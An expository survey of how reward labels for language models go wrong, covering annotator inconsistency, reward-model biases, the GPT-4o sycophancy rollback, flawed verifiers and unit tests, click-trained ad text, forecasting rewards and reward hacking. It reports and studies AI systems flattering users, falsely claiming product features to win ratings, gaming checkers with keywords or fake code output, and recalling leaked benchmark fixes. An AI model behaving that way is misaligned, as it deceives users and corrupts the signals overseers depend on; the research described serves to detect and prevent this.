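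Ratings also depended on wording. One PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. When the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time.

Some of this inconsistency looks systematic rather than random. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

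Consistent labels are not necessarily valid. If a developer uses "helpful" to mean "comforting" but an annotator always takes it to mean "informative", the annotator can label the same responses the same way every time without measuring what the developer intended.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is a weak safeguard. Wu asked people to pick the better of two answers and then justify their choice, but in 200 trials the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People did not report 91 percent of these swaps. Some may have noticed without objecting, so the result does not show that their original choices were arbitrary.

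### Length and style

Much of the newer evidence on annotators' shared tastes comes from tests of reward models, because researchers can have a model score thousands of altered answers. These tests show what the model learned, so they are only indirect evidence about the annotators.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people and models. A language model rewrote answers to add one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. Averaged over all five features, a model's choice conflicted with the majority of people in 39.4 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

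The researchers then looked at 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers had a list format, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, equivalent to 0.64 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. For jargon, the figures are 54.4 percent and 0.18 points. Some of this advantage may be deserved, because a writer who organises an answer well may also get more of it right.

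On the controlled pairs, however, the five features had an average correlation of −.12 with people's choices and +.36 with a reward model's. This suggests that even if annotators choose the better answer every time, a model may reward a feature that happened to accompany good answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the feature was worse, which reduced conflict with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

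Length and layout also matter when people judge answers to their own questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a model of these choices in which the two strongest predictors were more headings and greater length. Both predicted choices more strongly than whether the personal information available to the chatbot was relevant to the question.

Correcting for length can create the opposite error. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. They compared wrong answers with concise correct ones, which averaged 171 words, and with padded correct ones, which averaged 477. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they more often ranked the wrong answer above the correct one.

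Some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two methods of removing length effects lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer.

### Confident tone and agreement with the user

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise it, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo raised a similar concern about assertive tone that year in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

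Fein and colleagues measured the effect of tone on reward models by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to an answer. All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, though a good reward model should prefer the hedged one. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

To measure agreement with the user, researchers took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. In 24 to 63 percent of cases, the models then scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one.

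Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty for hedging by removing one direction from the model's internal activity, with no measurable loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The same method failed for agreement, because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Users are often right, so agreement with them is a partly valid predictor of a good answer.

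People may be less susceptible to flattery than these results suggest. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people chose the flattering version about half the time, as we would expect if flattery had no effect. But they were judging answers to someone else's question, and flattery may work better on the person being flattered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in which user feedback became a larger part of training. The company released the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

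The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's account gives no separate results for each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

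OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions and later called this decision "the wrong call".

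The trial with users could not serve as an independent check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so an answer that won approval through flattery could score well in both training and testing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a judgment, but users make it after they have had time to see how the advice turned out.

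### Testing on held-out preferences

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy. If the same annotators labelled both the training and test pairs, this measure can't reveal an error they share, as with the supervisors who liked a particular kind of university.

Suppose in every pair of answers, one is better and one is longer. In half the pairs, the better answer is also longer, and 80 percent of annotators choose it. In the other half, the better answer is shorter, and only 40 percent choose it. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these figures if being better adds 0.49 points to an answer's score and being longer adds 0.90.

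A reward model that learns these values will always rank the longer answer first. It will match 70 percent of the held-out choices but pick the better answer in only half of the pairs. A model that always picked the better answer would match 60 percent, so the developer would discard it. Comparing annotators with each other would not reveal the problem, because two of them would agree on 60 percent of pairs, and an accuracy of 70 percent would look excellent by comparison.

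Accuracy on preferences is also a poor measure of random error in the labels. Wu reversed a random share of the training labels for two reward models. Reversing 10 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. Reversing 16 percent of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33 percent halved it for the larger. The formula predicts this pattern because random reversals shrink the differences between scores without changing their order.

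The damage was clearer when Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers and used a model trained on the original labels to grade the choices. When half of the labels were reversed, the choices were no better than random. Yet the scores that the reward model trained on those labels gave its chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers to choose from increased.

To find an error that annotators share, a developer needs evidence that does not depend on their overall choices. Fein and colleagues used problems with known answers. Without known answers, a developer can at least change one feature at a time and measure how strongly it affects a score.

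### Model judges

Many developers now use language models as annotators because they are cheaper than people. Models also agree with each other more than people do, at over 90 percent compared with nearly 80 percent in *TaP*. This could be because models make fewer random errors or because they share more systematic ones, and agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in a different setting, where nine models rated how much AI could speed up each of 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The paper treats each rating as the true value plus three errors: one common to all the models, one specific to a model or its family, and one random. Averaging the nine models' ratings raised reliability from .75 to .96 but could not remove the common error, and the ratings did not show how large that error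 was.

The nine models' rankings of jobs agreed much more closely than their scores did. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. Switching between model versions from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching companies did.

Model judges share some errors that people make less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges preferred flattering answers roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when a chatbot ignores something relevant that a user said earlier. People recognised 94.4 percent of these errors, and the best model recognised 63.9 percent. Highlighting the relevant passages helped the models only slightly, so finding the information was not their main difficulty.

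Model judges can also change their verdicts under pressure. Wu told judges which answer they had chosen, then pushed them to change it. Across thirteen models, all older than the current ones, the median judge did so 91.4 percent of the time. A developer who questions a model's verdicts to check them may therefore be determining the answer.

A judge may share errors with the model it grades as well as with other judges. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. Fein and colleagues looked for a related effect in reward models by comparing the reward for each answer with how typical the answer was of each of ten language models' writing. The correlations averaged about .1, but each reward model had correlations of .2 to .4, positive or negative, with the style of some language models. A chatbot could therefore gain or lose reward for its style, regardless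 of content.

### When the judgment is the goal

Calling a preference an error requires a standard outside the preference, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. A preference for long answers is an error if it leads annotators to choose a wrong answer, but not if they are choosing an explanation for themselves and want more detail.

For some goals, no outside standard exists. If someone asks for a birthday message in a warm tone, that person's opinion of the tone is the ultimate criterion. A supervisor's rating differs because it is an opinion about work that exists independently of the supervisor.

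In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personal answer in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the other in 41.9 percent, and saw little difference in the rest. On the pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the personal answer 45 percent of the time, while a model judge with access to the same information chose it 67 percent of the time. Since the question was which answer these users wanted, the model judge was wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

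Such labels still need checking, because someone who gives a different answer three days later may have had no firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs that a preference is genuine: it stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what the person does.

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, which is also a problem when people want different things. If 60 percent of people want blunt advice and 40 percent want gentle advice, the blunt answer scores 0.41 points higher, and a chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer will be blunt with everyone. Neither group has made an error, so better annotators would not help. The developer has to ask users what they want or let the model's answers depend on who is asking.

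Who rates which response can also change how a trained model labels new ones. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated an organiser who wants a model to label more chatbot responses unsafe. Every judgment used in training is truthful, and the organiser can't alter any of them, but can use past judgments to decide who rates which response. Everyone's workload, the number of ratings per response and the demographic balance stay the same. In one design, the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points. In three others, it rose by 5 to 9 points, though one of these increases could be due to chance.

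Unlike taste, consent has to be given and cannot just be predicted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cautions that a predicted preference is not consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information. A model might correctly predict that a user would like an answer based on her medical history without her having agreed to let the company store it.

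## Outcome rewards for language models

A developer who doubts annotators' opinions can reward a model for results instead. The results closest to what the developer wants usually take the longest to arrive.

| Reward | What it measures | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | Seconds | The reasoning behind the answer |
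| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof is valid | Seconds or minutes | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Unit tests | Whether code gives the expected results on chosen cases | Seconds or minutes | Readability, documentation and untested cases |
| User behaviour | Clicks or purchases | Minutes to weeks | Whether the user was better off |
| Resolved forecast | Whether a predicted event happened | Days to years, or at once for past events | Whether the forecast helped anyone decide |
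| Consequences of advice | How things turned out for the person advised | Weeks to years, unless simulated | Whatever nobody records |

### How a verifiable reward trains a model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple version of the method. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. An answer earned an accuracy reward if its result matched the known solution or its code passed a set of tests. It also earned an equally weighted format reward if the reasoning appeared between the right tags, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself.

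The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is .25 and the standard deviation is .43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

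During training, the model's average accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek gave it no human solutions to imitate, because the company suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the reward did not penalize either problem. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of accuracy. DeepSeek used reward models for general questions with no answer to check, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them if it trained with them for longer.

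### Correct answers that checkers reject

A program that compares answers can reject a correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99 percent of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers. For example, a checker may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers. The checkers rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, apparently because these models solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

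The error rate also depends heavily on the checking software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewrites, and two configurations of one program disagreed on half of them. For one common configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on answers in a form it was supposed to handle.

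One remedy, used in *TinyV* (2025), is to have a small language model review the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. In their survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that this raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step 6 percent slower. They also note that nobody reported how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

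### Random and systematic checker errors

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, purely at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference between them is

1 − a − b

With a = .1 and b = .2, the difference is .7 instead of 1. Correct answers still get a higher reward on average, so the model still improves, though more slowly. When a and b add up to 1, the reward contains no information about correctness. When they add up to more than 1, training favours wrong answers.

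Experiments with random errors are broadly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. The model still scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. But a model from a different family collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30 percent of the questions.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the best unit-test score a coding model reached when the checker that rewarded it made errors at different rates. The score was .892 when the checker made each kind of error 5 percent of the time, .869 at 30 percent, and .781 at 50 percent, where its verdict was no better than a coin toss. Most of the score therefore didn't depend on the checker, and the loss at 30 percent is larger than it first appears, at about a fifth of the loss at 50 percent. These were mostly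 single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

Systematic errors can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time, so they could always compare the reward with the true accuracy.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
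|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The model learned to use another format when the checker rejected one. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer soon earned the full reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 64.3 percent with the keyword "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent with the perfect checker. The two keywords led to different results because the model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound reasoning, but worked in "python" by writing imitation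 code followed by an invented result.

Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate before training did not predict which of these outcomes would follow. A checker error that is rare at first can become common once training reinforces the outputs that the error rewards.

Choosing a checker is hard because language models recognise more correct answers than fixed rules do, but also accept more wrong ones. In one comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi, however, the language model did worse on both measures. It rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, while a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Huang and colleagues got their best result, a gain of 2.3 points, by consulting an ordinary language model only after the rules had rejected an answer. When they trained a checker for the task, it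 was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model being trained learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepted.

Wrong acceptances do not always have this effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak unit tests inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on new problems. The model evidently found no general trick for passing the weak tests.

A developer can't tell from the rewards alone how many accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases in which the checker gives the same verdicts. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, a tenth of them are wrong. Training proceeds identically in both and leaves identical records. Someone has to audit a sample of the accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. In the paper's experiments, using such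 audits to adjust training reduced the number of wrong answers accepted and increased the number of correct ones.

### Wrong answer keys and wrong theorems

Even when the comparison with the stored answer is perfect, the reward can be wrong if the stored answer is wrong. Some researchers had reported that models learned almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, models trained on the remaining wrong answers did 8 to 10 percent worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. In a database query-writing task, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent.

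Formal proofs avoid the need for an answer key. A program such as Lean checks every step, so a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. But that statement is usually a person's or a model's translation of a problem written in ordinary language. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of such statements and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic searches flagged 4,833 possible faults, 398 of which could be proved mechanically. These totals count some problems more than once because the variants overlap.

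Some translations had dropped a condition or half of the question. Others were wrong because of Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. Such errors can make a problem trivial or impossible, and so raise or lower a model's score. Lean's check on the proof is as good as a check can be, but whether the theorem is the right one to prove is still a matter of judgment.

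### Passing tests and writing mergeable code

Unit tests check correctness less fully than a proof checker does, because they only run a program on selected cases. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave a well-known set of coding problems 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by up to 29 percent. The original tests had missed many faulty programs.

Tests can also require things unrelated to the task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Each has tests based on the fix a human programmer originally wrote, which the model does not see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

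They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the task description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered work that was not included in the description. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

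OpenAI chose these problems because its model struggled with them, so the rate in the full set is probably lower. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, so the rate across all 500 is at least 16 percent.

In selection research terms, these tests contaminate the criterion, because a good programmer's score depends on guessing an arbitrary name. They also reward models that have seen the original solution. The original fixes and problem descriptions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of them. One of OpenAI's own models solved 31 problems that it had considered almost impossible. On one of these problems, the model's reasoning included a detail that the tests required but that was missing from the task. The detail came from the project's later release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research group Epoch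 AI now marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Tests can also make the opposite error and pass code that nobody would want to use. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 submissions and found that none was good enough to merge, or add to the project's shared code, without further work. These included the four that had passed every test.

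All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Only one had code that behaved incorrectly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair submissions that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the original programmers had spent on a typical task. The tests therefore measured something useful but left out about a third of the work, which is criterion deficiency, as with the military tests that left out effort.

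METR's staff did not run these projects, and four submissions is a very small sample. A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four active maintainers from three projects review 296 submissions by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. To find out how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 percent.

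METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a model with 34 percent approval scored 50. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have turned down about half of the submissions that passed the tests. Each model had only one attempt, without the feedback a human programmer would receive, and newer models may do better.

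Here the maintainers' judgment is a more trustworthy measure than the outcome of the tests. Maintainers disagree with past decisions about a third of the time, much as supervisors disagree about employees, but they consider all of the work. Tests give almost the same result every time but cover only part of it. A reward based on the tests will not teach a model to write documentation, however many problems the developer adds.

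### An advertising model trained on clicks

Companies with many users can reward a model for what people do after seeing its output. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model Meta trained this way. An advertiser enters ad text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to use.

To build the reward, the researchers looked for past advertisements that had run with several texts but the same image, title and intended audience. They paired the texts and labelled the one with the higher click rate as better. Neither text could get more clicks simply because it came with a better picture, so this method avoids the problem of comparing salespeople with unequal districts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the better text, then used its scores, with a penalty for long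 texts, to train AdLlama.

They compared AdLlama with the model they had started from, which had learned to imitate good advertisements written by contractors and a larger language model. For ten weeks between February and April 2024, they gave each of 34,849 American advertisers one of the two models at random. The advertisers created about 640,000 variations of their advertisements. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher click rate (p = .03) and created 18.5 percent more variations, which suggests that they liked its proposals.

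Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the improvement, although a result with p = .03 leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The experiment does not show that clicks are a better label than opinions. AdLlama received the same training as the imitation model plus a further stage based on real results, and no third group of advertisers received a model trained on annotators' preferences.

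It also does not show that the new advertisements sold more. Jiang and colleagues write in a footnote that they used clicks, although advertisers usually want purchases, because purchases are too rare and so too noisy. If 10,000 people see an advertisement, 300 click on it and 5 percent of those buy something, there are 15 sales. Comparing two texts by sales would then take about 20 times as many views as comparing them by clicks with the same precision.

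If AdLlama raises clicks to 320, more than 4.7 percent of the people who click must still buy for sales to increase. A text that exaggerates to attract clicks could easily push the share who buy below that. It would count as a success in the experiment, because the researchers both trained and tested the model on clicks.

By rewarding clicks rather than purchases, Meta reduced random error but accepted the risk of systematic error. A small advertiser may have no alternative, but a company with billions of views can average out a great deal of noise. It therefore has more reason to use purchases, at least to check whether the texts with the most clicks also sell the most. Even purchases would reflect the advertiser's goal rather than the viewer's, since the viewer may regret buying.

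### Forecasts that events confirm or refute

Forecasting offers a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The model states how likely an event is, and the event then happens or doesn't. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. The model also received news headlines relevant to each question. *FutureWorld* (2026) puts the number of resolved questions at more than 110,000 and describes the reward as the negative of the Brier score:

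Brier score = (stated probability − result)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Forecasters score best on average when they report their uncertainty honestly. If an event really has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says .7 will average .7 × .3² + .3 × .7² = .21. Saying .9 raises the average to .25, and saying 1 raises it to .30.

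Turtel and colleagues report that their model was at least as accurate as o1, a leading model at the time, and much better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often events happened. In a simulation, bets based on its forecasts earned a return of more than 10 percent.

A single result is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten. Some developers therefore use the prediction market's price as the label, since a price of 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 70 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats these prices as the best available approximation to the true probabilities. The price is less noisy than the result, but it is a pooled human judgment. If bettors overrate famous candidates, a model trained on prices will learn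 to overrate them too, while a model trained on results can learn to correct the error. Prices may still be the better label when there are few questions to train on.

Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but the scores are useful as rewards only if the model doesn't already know what happened. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searched the web for its own evidence, which made it especially likely to find the answers. They therefore filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date. After training on about 2,100 resolved questions, the model scored .254 on a variant of the Brier score across 265 test questions, compared with .256 for Claude Opus 4.5. With so few questions, that difference is effectively a tie, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run. *FutureWorld* instead uses questions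 about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak, but the developer has to wait for them.

Forecasting questions are also a selected group. A market needs a clear rule for deciding who won and enough people who want to bet. These requirements exclude most of the predictions that matter to an ordinary person, such as whether a particular course of study will lead to a good job.

### Judging advice by its simulated consequences

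Companies often ask users to rate a chatbot's advice right away, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such a rating is a prediction. A shopper who likes a chatbot's advice expects the product to be good, and that expectation comes partly from the chatbot. A model can therefore earn a high rating by raising the user's expectations instead of giving good advice.

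Their remedy is to let evaluators see what happened before they give their rating. Since real consequences are slow and may hurt people, they simulate them. The main experiment takes place in an imaginary shop. The chatbot can see a table of three products, with the price and eight features of each, but the customer can't and has to ask. The training then has four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and buys one of the products or nothing.
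2. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted.
3. A simulated evaluator compares two such experiences and says which was better.
4. The chatbot learns from these preferences in the usual way.

In the comparison condition, the evaluator gave its preference without seeing the result. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer and the evaluator and also simulated the results. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on 1,200 further cases.

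They knew every product's features, so they could measure how well customers really did. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 and the customer paid $1,250 for another suitable one, the score was 0.8.

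When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true score fell below zero, which means they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the customer wanted an 8K television and the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had this resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Its customers' true scores rose along with their satisfaction and ended above zero. The researchers found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses. In a study with human participants, hindsight training improved both satisfaction and results.

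The method can remove the incentive to mislead even if the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator can run without the conversation as input, so nothing the chatbot says can change how well the product performs in the simulation. But the simulator's errors can still affect what the chatbot learns. For instance, if the simulation wrongly makes expensive products always last longer, the chatbot will learn to recommend expensive products.

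The shop is also an easy case, because a table lists everything that matters about each product. For advice about a career or an illness, the simulator would have to predict the consequences without such a table, and the evaluator would be judging that prediction. A developer could test the simulator by following up with a few real users and comparing their outcomes with its predictions.

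## What changes when a system is optimised against its label

Rewarding a model for high scores changes the model, whereas an employer who hires by test score only chooses among existing people. A validity coefficient describes only the employer's situation, because it is calculated from a population that the measure did not shape. Training can fill a model's output with answers that were very rare in that population.

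*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this difference into its definition of reward hacking. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal under a "base policy", which is how the system behaved before optimisation. Reward hacking means optimising such a proxy and achieving less of the true goal than the base policy did. In one example, a controller steers some of the cars in simulated traffic. In ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a controller could raise the average by keeping cars waiting on a slip road so that the motorway stays clear, which would lengthen the waiting drivers' commutes.

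### How a valid label fails among the highest scores

Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. For ordinary answers, score and quality both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at .60. But one answer in a hundred uses a trick that earns a score of 5 even though its quality is −2. Across all answers, the correlation is still .44, slightly higher than the average validity of a structured interview. The table shows what happens if the developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

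| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer uses the trick | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.87 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | −0.72 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers improves quality, but choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred gives worse quality than choosing at random, even though the score keeps rising. Without the trick, quality would have reached 1.50 with a hundred answers and 1.94 with a thousand. If the trick were ten times rarer, the overall correlation would be .58 and the highest-scoring of a hundred answers would average 1.17 in quality, but the highest-scoring of a thousand would still average −0.55.

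Reinforcement learning resembles picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger and larger set, because it keeps making high-scoring answers more common. A test on ordinary answers is unlikely to reveal a trick that earns a high score without making the answer better, because few of those answers contain it.

Checking the correlation again after training may not help either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared proxy and true rewards in four simulated environments. Models hacked the reward even where the two had a clear positive correlation. The correlation fell during training but stayed high, and it was negative in only one environment. A correlation doesn't depend on the average level of either reward, so the true reward can fall in every run while runs with higher proxy rewards still have higher true rewards.

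One defence is to limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, which is like stopping at ten answers in the table. The developer then has to know when to stop, and the scores don't show that. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a model against a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one, so a trick that works on only one of them gains less. The developer must still estimate that correlation, which requires some measurements of the goal itself.

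### Applicants and employees who respond to incentives

Hiring comes closest to this problem when applicants try to raise their scores. Suppose a personality questionnaire correlates .40 with job performance when people answer honestly, and a firm hires the top 5 percent of scorers. Then suppose one applicant in ten fakes, which adds 1.5 standard deviations to their score, and that faking is unrelated to how well they would work. The correlation falls only to .36, but fakers make up 61 percent of the people hired. The average performance of those hired drops from 0.83 to 0.66 standard deviations above that of the average applicant.

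If every applicant faked equally well, the ranking would stay the same. A study of current employees could miss the problem altogether, because they have little to gain by faking. Coaching is harder to classify, because an arithmetic course improves both the score and the work, while a course in guessing what the examiner wants improves only the score.

Employees also respond to incentives after they are hired. In his 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of organisations that rewarded one behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hoped for good teaching but mainly rewarded research.

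Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained mathematically why this happens and why a stronger incentive can make it worse. In their main case, how hard an employee finds the work depends only on their total attention across all tasks. Suppose a school can measure how well pupils learn basic skills but not how curious they become. An hour spent on either is equally hard for the teacher, so with any bonus for test scores, a teacher who cares only about pay and effort spends every hour on basic skills. If teachers will do some work without a bonus, a fixed salary can be better for the school, even though the test accurately measures what it covers.

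The case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the other tasks competing for a worker's attention become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why a newspaper might pay freelancers by the word but give staff reporters a fixed salary. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks in another.

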